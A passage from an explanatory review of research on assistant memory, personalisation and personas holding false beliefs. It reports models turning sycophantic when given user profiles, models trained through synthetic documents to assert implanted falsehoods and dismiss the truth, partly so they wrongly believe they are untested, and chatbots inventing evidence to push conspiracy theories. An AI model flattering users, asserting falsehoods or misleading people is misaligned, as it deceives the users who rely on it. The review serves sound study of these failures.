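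Two design choices limit how far these figures apply to memory in general. The researchers left out requests that depended on earlier conversations, where memory should help most. They also kept only the 15 of each person's 100 requests for which memory changed the answer most, so the results don't show how often memory makes a noticeable difference. The participants' preferences weren't entirely consistent. When ten of them repeated the task three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

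### Wrong answers that come from the user's history

A user's history can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues call this a personalisation-induced hallucination, and define it by comparing two answers to the same question x, one given with the user's history u and one without:

error(x, u) = 1 if the answer with u is wrong and the answer without u is right; otherwise 0

The definition excludes questions that the model gets wrong with or without the history. It also excludes questions that the model gets right only with the history, so the number of errors that meet the definition is not the net effect on accuracy.

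To find such errors, the researchers paired the history of each of 500 users with a factual question that requires several steps of reasoning. For each past session, software found the ten most similar questions in the collection. It then ranked each user's questions by how often and how closely they matched the history, kept the top 100, and drew one. The question was close in subject to the user's past conversations, but those conversations didn't contain the answer. The researchers chose this combination because they expected it to mislead models most.

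The prompts made the problem worse by telling the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which is the wrong source for a factual question that the history doesn't cover. A model that accurately replied that the history didn't mention the subject would get no credit.

Under these conditions, the three models answered only 9% to 40% of the factual questions correctly, and accuracy fell further as the prompt included more of the history. This shows that a history can badly mislead a small model in a difficult case, but it gives almost no evidence about the error rate in ordinary use, where most questions don't closely resemble an old conversation and the prompt doesn't have to tell the model to rely on one.

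The proposed explanation concerns the model's internal activity. If h(x) is the activity for a question alone and h(x, u) the activity when the history is included, the history causes a shift:

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

Shifting a model's internal activity in some directions changes the style of its answer, and shifting it in others changes which facts it produces. Sun and colleagues argue that the shift caused by a user's history overlaps with the factual directions, so personal information also pushes the model towards different facts. If the shift were at right angles to those directions, the history could change the tone without changing the facts.

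Their main evidence is that the history changed the activity more when the resulting answer was wrong than when it was right. But they averaged the activity over the words of each answer, and a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so a difference would appear whatever caused the error. They also found that the history made the correct answer less likely mainly in the models' later layers. This helps to locate the problem, but doesn't show that personal information is more distracting than other text. An encyclopedia article on a similar subject might distract the model just as much, and the experiment didn't test this.

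The researchers then tested whether the errors would spread to people learning from the model, using two very small models as stand-ins for students. Four larger models acted as teachers, with or without a user's history. Each student asked follow-up questions until it reported that it understood, then answered a question it had previously got wrong. Students were 10.5% less accurate on average when their teacher had a user's history.

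However, the comparison wasn't fair. The ordinary teachers had instructions to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teachers had instructions to answer concisely from the chat history. Some of the 10.5% may therefore be due to shorter explanations. A model playing a curious schoolchild also can't check a textbook or notice that an answer seems off topic, so the result is a reason to run the experiment with people but can't be used to estimate its outcome.

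### Irrelevant details and missing options

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of a profile from that of retrieved conversations by testing 13 models under four conditions: neither, profile only, conversations only, and both. They generated the conversations to be close to the subject of the question without helping to answer it, and scored three possible harms from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. The first score falls when an answer brings in irrelevant details about the user. The second is the share of useful options that an answer includes, and the third measures resistance to sycophancy. The table shows the scores with neither kind of context and with both:

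| Model | Avoids irrelevant details | Includes useful options | Resists sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86 | 87 → 35 | 76 → 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 34 | 86 → 35 | 49 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 → 22 | 71 → 22 | 55 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 → 50 | 80 → 37 | 100 → 40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 → 62 | 78 → 49 | 100 → 45 |
| Average of 13 models | 100 → 54 | 81 → 40 | 87 → 25 |

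The average falls are 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. By contrast, in a comparison of three models, a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge by at most 4.3%. The researchers had even reworded the questions in a conversational style that might invite a personal answer.

The two sets of figures differ so much because they measure different things. A model without a profile has no personal details to mention, so its score for avoiding them is almost automatically 100. The score falls when models have a profile because they often mention it unnecessarily. This may be irritating or intrusive, but the answer can still be correct. In the cold example, telling the nurse that antibiotics don't work "as you'll know from your hospital shifts" would lower the score without making the answer less accurate.

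The score for useful options needs similar care. Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users and pooled the suggestions that the model made to all of them, about 20 for each request. They then marked which suggestions would be useful to each user:

share included = useful options in the answer / all useful options for that user

An answer that recommends the best five of 12 useful options scores 42%, although many people would rather read five good suggestions than twelve. A lower score may therefore reflect either better selection or a real loss to the user. The second possibility is worrying because the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. If a model leaves out a useful option more often for women than for men, the women affected have no way of noticing.

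Profiles lowered scores much more than retrieved conversations did. Adding a profile lowered the score for irrelevant details by about 2 points on the original five-point scale, while adding conversations had almost no effect. The sycophancy score fell by about 2.1 points with the profile and about 0.6 with the conversations. Adding both did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This matters for product design because a profile accompanies every question, whereas a search retrieves conversations only when they seem relevant.

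The models differed most in how readily they mentioned irrelevant details. With a profile alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.

### Agreement with a user the model knows

Most tests of sycophancy give the model a single message and no information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks as they would normally use an AI system. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from budgeting to statistics.

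The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile, which was a summary of those conversations. The changes are in percentage points:

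| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short summary had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The summary can't contain more information, but it came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the user's history. Models may interpret that instruction partly as a request to please the user. Llama's result is less reliable because many of the long histories made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the real ones.

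Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made Llama and Gemini more sycophantic, by 15 and 9 points respectively. So context length accounts for part of the effect in these models.

The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. Giving the models a student's history made no overall difference to these ratings. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Better memory could make this problem worse by helping models infer what users believe.

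Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, traced the tendency to three possible sources. The first was the data developers use in training, which records which answers people prefer. In three large datasets, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right. But when users made an invalid moral claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters from five countries in another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

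The second source was the instructions developers give to models that score answers during training. The researchers asked a model to write scoring rules for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under rules that promoted one of 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the rules promoted the opposite. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it.

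User profiles, the third source, had the largest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a model given a particular invented user's profile. The scoring penalised agreement only when it was inappropriate. Adding the user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

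The comparisons indicate that a profile has to fit the user's message to increase inappropriate agreement substantially. A different user's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.45 points. Conversations full of personal content had an effect of roughly 2 points, even when they came from a different user. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.42 points.

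Adding a user's profile increased sycophancy by about 7 points in one study, by up to 45 in another, and by an average of about 56 on the scale used by Wang and colleagues. The figures differ mostly because the studies define sycophancy differently. Wang and colleagues scored any shift from a general answer towards the user's preferences, even on questions where a different emphasis might be reasonable. Jain and colleagues used only cases in which a crowd had judged the user to be at fault. The 7-point figure is the best guide to the average because it comes from the study with the most careful definition and the widest range of models, although that study's users were also invented.

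Results for one company's models can also vary from test to test. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the study with students, but a profile lowered the later GPT-5.4's resistance to sycophancy from 76 to 10 on Wang and colleagues' scale. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed in the 14-model test, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly in Wang and colleagues' test. These are different models, but one good result is not enough to call any company's assistant immune.

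### Changes in reasoning

Many requests for advice have no checkable answer, so a profile might influence the advice without producing errors that can be counted. Fang and colleagues looked for this influence in the reasoning that models write out. They collected 422 questions involving trade-offs and had people confirm that the answers shouldn't depend on the user's age, gender, job or other attributes. They then added a sentence about the user to each question and compared the reasoning with and without it.

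Another model labelled each step of the reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal feeling. The researchers aligned the two sequences of labels as closely as possible and calculated a drift score:

drift = cost of mismatched labels in the best alignment / length of the longer sequence

For example, if the reasoning is labelled protective, protective, practical without a profile and personal, protective, practical with a profile, one of the three labels differs, so the drift is 0.33. In one of the study's examples, a description of the user shifted the reasoning from protection and ethical responsibility to emotional depth and authentic connection.

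To account for ordinary variation, the researchers also tried adding meaningless text, such as filler words and extra spaces, which caused no significant drift. Irrelevant facts about the user caused significant drift in all four models and for all ten kinds of attribute. The effect was 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations in Qwen3 4B and 0.77 to 0.90 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but about 0.35 to 0.49 in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning that a user was transgender or disabled tended to cause the largest changes, while education and age had smaller effects.

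People rated the answers as less helpful and more distracted, though the questions had no single right answer and the final advice often remained sensible. The researchers had removed questions where the attribute mattered, so it is hard to see the change in reasoning as useful adaptation. A disabled user who asks how to handle a dispute with a colleague may get advice based on different priorities from everybody else's, without having asked for it. The method examines only the reasoning a model writes down, which may not fully reflect how it reached its answer.

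### Withholding memory when a question doesn't need it

The benefits and harms of memory mostly occur on different questions, which suggests using it selectively. The simplest way is to tell the model to use memory sparingly. In the experiment with 87 people, participants preferred answers without memory by 14.7 points when the model was told to use memory aggressively. When it was told to use memory with restraint, they preferred answers with memory, but only by 2.7 points.

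A second approach is to have the model consider, before it answers, whether it needs the user's information. When Wang and colleagues tried this on five models, it worked well against irrelevant details, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 to 81. But the models still included only 36% to 53% of the useful options, and their resistance to sycophancy reached only 21 to 56 out of 100. It is much harder for a model to ignore the user's opinions than to stop mentioning the user's job.

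The correction method in *When Personalization Misleads* acts on the model's internal activity instead. It first finds the layer where a user's history most affects the chance of a correct answer. A small classifier then reads the activity at that layer, h, and estimates the probability p that the history is doing harm. The most successful version chooses between two adjustments:

- if p is at or above a threshold, new activity = h − v
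- if p is below it, new activity = h + γ(p − 0.5)s

The first removes the shift v that the history caused. The second adds a nudge of strength γ along s, a direction from personal answers towards factual ones. In Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved history, together they raised accuracy on the factual questions from 8.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on the personal questions hardly changed, from 35.6% to 34.8%. The nudge on its own reached only 31.2% on the factual questions, so most of the gain came from removing the shift. The method also recovered 7 points of the simulated students' accuracy, which suggests that shorter explanations were not the only reason they had learned less.

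The classifier's task was easy, however, because half the questions were purely factual and half purely personal. Some questions are both, such as one about cold remedies from someone with high blood pressure. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which the company running the model has but outside developers often don't.

The wording of a question may be enough to tell whether the model should use the user's history. Deng trained a small classifier to choose between retrieval and an adapter from the question's wording alone. It chose correctly about 89% of the time and did better than methods that relied on the main model's confidence. Deciding whether to use memory at all is a slightly different task, but the wording should help there too, since "what did I decide about the flat?" needs the user's history and "do antibiotics cure colds?" doesn't.

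A rough calculation shows when such a filter is useful. Suppose memory raises accuracy by 32 percentage points on questions that need it, as retrieval did in Deng's test, and lowers it by 4 points on all others, close to the worst loss on standard tests. Memory that is always on then improves overall accuracy if more than 11% of questions need it. With a filter that is right 89% of the time, memory helps if more than about 1.5% do. The filter beats permanent memory until about half of all questions need the user's history, after which it withholds useful memories too often. These numbers come from different models and tests. The calculation also counts a forgotten detail and a false fact as equally bad, so the real case for a filter is probably somewhat stronger.

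Selective use can't solve sycophancy in personal advice. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to snap at their sister may get much better advice from an assistant that remembers the family's history, but that history also makes the assistant more likely to take the user's side. A filter would correctly let the history through because it may improve the advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. One option is to store circumstances, such as an allergy or a job, and leave out opinions. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, since reversing the preference in a user's profile reversed the slant of 94.8% of the answers they tested. But Fang and colleagues found that answers also drifted when the model was given only circumstances, so this would be a partial remedy.

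Training is another option, but results so far are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained three small models to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contained irrelevant personal details. In the best version of Qwen3 4B, the drift score fell from 0.242 to 0.204, but the share of exact instructions the model followed also fell, from 53% to 47%. In Gemma 2 2B, drift fell from 0.309 to 0.186, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 50%.

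Companies that use automatic scoring to decide when memory helps may train their models to use memory more often than users want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67% of the time, and an openly available reward model 81%. A reward model trained on the participants' choices predicted their preferences with 73% accuracy, compared with 58% for the GPT-5.2 judge.

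Users can stop an assistant from using memory themselves. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes temporary chats, which don't use memory. OpenAI also lets people turn off the use of past conversations while keeping saved memories. These controls suit someone who wants a second opinion from an assistant that doesn't know them. They are less useful to someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds and has no reason to suspect that an old conversation is affecting the answer.

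## Experiments with personas that hold false beliefs

A warm tone, an assigned role or a user's history can lead a model to say false things as a side effect. A company could also deliberately offer a persona with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a flat-earther. Some people would enjoy such a persona or learn from it, while others might believe its false claims. The effect depends largely on how the persona uses those beliefs.

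### Reporting, performing and asserting a belief

Suppose a user asks an astrologer persona whether to sign a lease next Thursday, when Mercury will be in retrograde (appearing to move backwards across the sky). Astrologers traditionally advise against signing contracts then. There is no good evidence that leases signed during a retrograde turn out worse.

The persona can *report* the belief by saying that astrologers would advise waiting, adding that nothing supports this, and suggesting that the user decide based on the rent and the terms. Everything it says is true, and the user also learns what astrologers think.

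If the user has set up a fiction, the persona can perform the false belief. In a story set at a Victorian fair, a fortune-teller might beg her client not to pick up the pen. Her warning is false, but the user knows it is part of the story.

The persona can also *assert* the belief. If a user with a real lease to sign asks what to do, "Mercury is in retrograde, so wait until next month" is a false answer to a factual question, and the user may lose the flat by following it.

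The same words can be a performance or an assertion, depending on what the user wants and has agreed to. That can change during a conversation, for example when someone who has enjoyed talking to a fortune-teller persona for twenty minutes mentions a real lease.

### How well models keep the acts apart

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten role-play in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chakras was 77.8% without the role-play and 0% after it. On basic science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, so a general knowledge test would have shown almost none of the damage.

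The researchers also tracked a direction in the model's internal activity that normally separates true answers from false ones. During the role-play, the false answers about chakras moved to the true side. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, its answers on that subject switched sides with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. Even so, a user who asks a sincere question in the middle of the role-play could still get the character's answer.

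Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. After the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, its internal separation between true and false hardly changed. Writing about an astrologer may therefore be safer for an assistant than speaking as one, although the researchers tested only a few conversations and stories.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested more directly whether a model reports a false fact as coming from its prompt or asserts it as its own knowledge. The researchers put a false fact in a marked part of Qwen3 8B's system prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked questions that depended on it. When the untrained model used the fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from its prompt. On simple questions,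 it used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts, putting each document's fact in the same part of the prompt. The trained model used new false facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time. In one example, it also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger want such models for safety tests, where it can help if a model wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. They advise against using the method in products, but their results show that a developer can train a model to stop saying where a claim came from.

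### Motivated reasoning in personas

People often reason towards conclusions that suit their identity, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which people interpreted data about gun control. Someone whose political identity depends on gun control working may assume that it works, and then conclude that the data confirm it. Being good with numbers can make this easier, because it helps people explain away awkward figures. If models behave similarly, a more capable model playing an astrologer could be more persuasive without being more accurate.

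Models without an assigned identity don't seem to show the motivated reasoning found in people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models. The original studies involved 8,558 people. In one, people who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same texts and cues, at least 44 times for each version, and checked whether their opinions rose and fell in the same pattern as people's. The models' average correlations with the human results ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Several models declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons.

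Assigning a model an identity changes the conclusions it reaches. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that relied on persuasion techniques. When models played left-wing or right-wing users, their endorsements were more polarised, especially for messages that used these techniques. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas also shifted models' answers to a political questionnaire, with larger shifts in larger models. A persona's occupation or interests could shift the answers too, so a company might unintentionally give a persona political leanings.

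These results don't establish motivated reasoning, because a model that plays a partisan and endorses partisan messages is following its instructions. A better test would give the persona a task that the model can otherwise do, such as reading a table of figures, and see whether it makes more mistakes when the right answer is unwelcome to the persona. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found something like motivated reasoning in models with assigned traits. One used political affiliation and gender, and the other used occupations and goals. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer had models summarise court decisions as a judge, prosecutor or attorney, and examined which facts and reasoning the summaries included. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic details to the prompt in one of their own four studies, some of the same models still didn't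 follow the human pattern.

Giving a model an identity reliably changes its conclusions, and there is some evidence that it also distorts how the model handles evidence. Users have reason to be wary even if only the conclusions change, because an astrologer persona comparing two job offers may reason carefully while assuming that astrology works.

### Training a model to hold a falsehood

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures *belief depth*, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. This avoids the philosophical question of whether a language model can literally believe anything. A deep belief affects the model's answers to related questions and persists when challenged, and the model's internal activity for it resembles its activity for true statements.

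They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. The simplest was a system prompt, for which they wrote 20 persuasive versions and kept the best. Another was to edit the weights associated with the fact directly. The most elaborate was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which works as follows:

1. A language model describes in detail a world in which the fact is true.
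2. It writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook pages.
3. The developer mixes these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trains the model on all of them.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely models applied this belief, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false temperature in these tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to produce this effect.

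To test the two successful methods, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the belief, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4 of it. A Qwen3 32B model trained on documents also kept its false beliefs through as many as 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

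Training implanted blatant falsehoods less reliably. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths using the internal representations of a smaller Llama model. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events.

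An astrologer persona created only by a system prompt would therefore probably give way to a determined user, while one trained on thousands of astrological texts might argue back. Even the trained persona could be fragile, because astrology conflicts with so much basic science. A subtle error, such as a slightly wrong dose of a medicine, might be much harder to correct. Sutradhar and Roger's method falls between prompting and full training. When a user twice told their model that it was wrong, it kept the false fact more often than an untrained model did, but less often than a model trained on that one fact.

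Labelling the training texts as fiction mostly fails to prevent the problem. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3 8B on false documents with strongly worded warnings at the beginning and end. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Models trained on labelled documents identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, although models understand such warnings when they appear in a prompt.

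Penman got much better results by changing the training process instead of the text. A separate module adjusts each update to the weights so that the model learns both what the documents claim and that the claims are fictional. Models trained this way identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents carried no warnings. The module takes about 190 hours of GPU time to build and then works on new documents, so a company could in principle use it to train an astrologer persona that can identify its astrology as false.

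A belief may pass tests of belief depth without being fully genuine. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that an implanted belief passed similar tests but didn't affect what the model learned from later training in the way a real belief should.

### A belief that spread to other questions

The facts in these experiments were narrow, but Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, implanted a much broader belief about what kind of people use AI. They began with 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher asking an assistant to survey a field. A language model then wrote four matched sets of about 12,000 documents each. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply finishing the task. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 32B on each set.

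The copies came to endorse the descriptions they had read. Their estimates of users' motives still differed when a system message warned them that their training had included false information, though a single message is a milder challenge than a debate. Even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone.

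The model that had read about exploitative users also expressed less trust in people generally and rated the world as less good and less safe. It attributed bad motives to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. When a request could serve good or bad ends, it was equally suspicious whether it had seen a record of well-meaning requests or of exploitative ones. It helped less with harmless requests and more with malicious ones than the original model did.

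In a simple trust game, the model received $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return part of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the suspicious model sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was specific to people. When one suspicious model joined four ordinary ones in managing a simulated fishery, none of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months, compared with 14 of 15 when a model that had read about helpful users took its place.

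Kumar and colleagues checked whether gloomy text alone could explain the results. Training on stories of undeserved misfortune didn't produce the same beliefs or the same suspicion of users. Compared with the original model, the suspicious model gave less trusting answers on questionnaires but sent more money in the trust game when it had no information about the other player. Some trust game results also differed on a second model.

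This gives companies a reason to keep false beliefs out of a model's weights. The prompt-only chakra role-play barely changed the model's answers about basic science. A persona trained to see conspiracies everywhere might also become suspicious of its users, and tests that cover only conspiracy theories would miss that.

### Persuasion towards and away from conspiracy theories

Warm models sometimes affirm false beliefs that users already hold. A persona with false beliefs of its own could also persuade people of new ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four trials with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They first reported the work in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

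Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average in the first trial was 55. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it, and asked for a new rating afterwards. The first trial used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, and the third told that version to argue only with accurate information. The fourth used four newer models, whose instructions allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points:

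| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for a falsehood, but it more often produced large changes. In the first trial, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the truth also had a clearly larger effect on what people were willing to post. In the fourth trial, arguing against a theory cut the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points.

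In the first two trials, people also rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and found its arguments stronger. Their trust in AI also rose somewhat more after talking to it. A company that judged personas by user ratings would therefore probably prefer the one that spread falsehoods.

Correction worked very well. After the final ratings, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first trial, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. But the correction combined an admission with a rebuttal, so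 it is unclear which had more effect. It also came straight after the deception, so it is unclear whether either would work a month later.

Requiring accuracy cut the standard model's ability to promote conspiracies by almost two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In 14.8% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered people's belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as persuasive as before. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop in its ability to promote conspiracies, and the conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory account for the rest.

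The remaining 4.6 points show the limits of checking facts one at a time. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points.

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that won't assert falsehoods on demand, though most of the models in these trials would. The trials deliberately used undecided people, so the results may not predict the effect on firm believers or firm sceptics.

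### Debunking theories about recent events

Old conspiracy theories have had decades of rebuttals, which a model can learn in training. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could also reduce belief within days of an event, when little evidence exists. They recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who held such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

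Participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, read a list of known facts, or chatted with the model about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump trial and 7.5 in the Kirk trial. Compared with the fact list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. In the Trump trial, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution about what was still unknown.

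These effects are smaller than the drops of 11 to 25 points in the other trials, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. The people studied after the assassination attempts already leaned towards believing in a conspiracy, and the chatbot had less evidence to use. The larger drops also compare beliefs before and after the chats, with no comparison group, although earlier research with the same method found that unrelated chats hardly change beliefs.

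The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no significant difference to beliefs about a new mass shooting, but general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

There is little evidence that a sympathetic persona corrects people more effectively. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments in which 705 politically diverse Americans checked headlines with chatbots that did or didn't share their politics. Both kinds of chatbot lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones. Shared politics helped slightly with true headlines far from the user's own views,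 but not with false ones. People also changed their minds when the chatbot's fact-check was wrong.

### The case for such personas

A ban on personas with false beliefs would rule out many valuable uses. Novelists need villains who hold mistaken views. A history student might understand the sixteenth century better by questioning an astronomer who is certain that the sun goes round the Earth. Someone preparing to debate a climate sceptic needs to practise against a persona that argues the sceptic's case properly rather than conceding every point. In all these cases the user has asked for a performance and knows that it is one.

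Debate practice still carries some risk, because a student who is unsure about a subject might be swayed by an hour of one-sided argument. The 12-point rise in the conspiracy trials can't be applied directly to debate practice, since the trial participants hadn't agreed to an exercise. The success of correction suggests ending each session with the best case for the other side as a simple precaution.

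Religious personas need separate treatment, because many religious claims can't be checked and reasonable people disagree about them. A Catholic who asks how to prepare for confession wants an answer from within the tradition. An assistant can give one by reporting what the Church teaches, and the answer is accurate whether or not the doctrine is true. Some users would value the warmth and familiarity of a persona that speaks as a believer, and this does little harm while the subject is faith. But whether prayer can replace insulin is a medical question, and every persona has to give the same answer.

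### Labels and stepping out of role

A company could add a notice to a persona saying that it is an astrologer and that astrology has no scientific support. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides indirect evidence that people pay attention to such notices. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message warned participants that it was biased against their party.

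In that experiment ChatGPT was correcting people's mistakes, so the warning made them less likely to accept accurate information. A general label lowers trust in everything a persona says, including the parts that are right. It also appears before the conversation starts, when the user may have no serious question in mind. A label is a reasonable minimum for an entertainment product, but a user who asks about a real lease can still get a false answer.

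The ability to step out of role meets the objection more fully, because it replaces the false answer with a true one when the user needs it. In the conspiracy trials, admitting the deception and rebutting the false claims more than reversed the effect of the deception. Models also seem able to step out of role. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakra role-play in which the assistant criticised its earlier claims, the model's internal activity moved partway back towards the truth. Prompted personas have an advantage here because, as Slocum and colleagues found, prompted beliefs often collapse under challenge. That would be a weakness in a safety test, but it is useful in a product whose users may need a straight answer.

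The model has to drop the persona without being asked, because a user who trusts the astrologer won't think to ask for a second opinion. A company can test for this by running long role-plays, inserting a sincere question with real consequences, and counting how often the model answers it correctly. The questions should cover the persona's own subject, since that is where the chakra role-play caused harm.

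## Surveys and trials with human users

Researchers use surveys to find out what people want from an assistant, because experiments on models alone can only measure things like how often answers are false or flattering. They test whether the answers help people by running randomised trials, in which each participant is assigned an assistant at random.

### How much people disagree about answers

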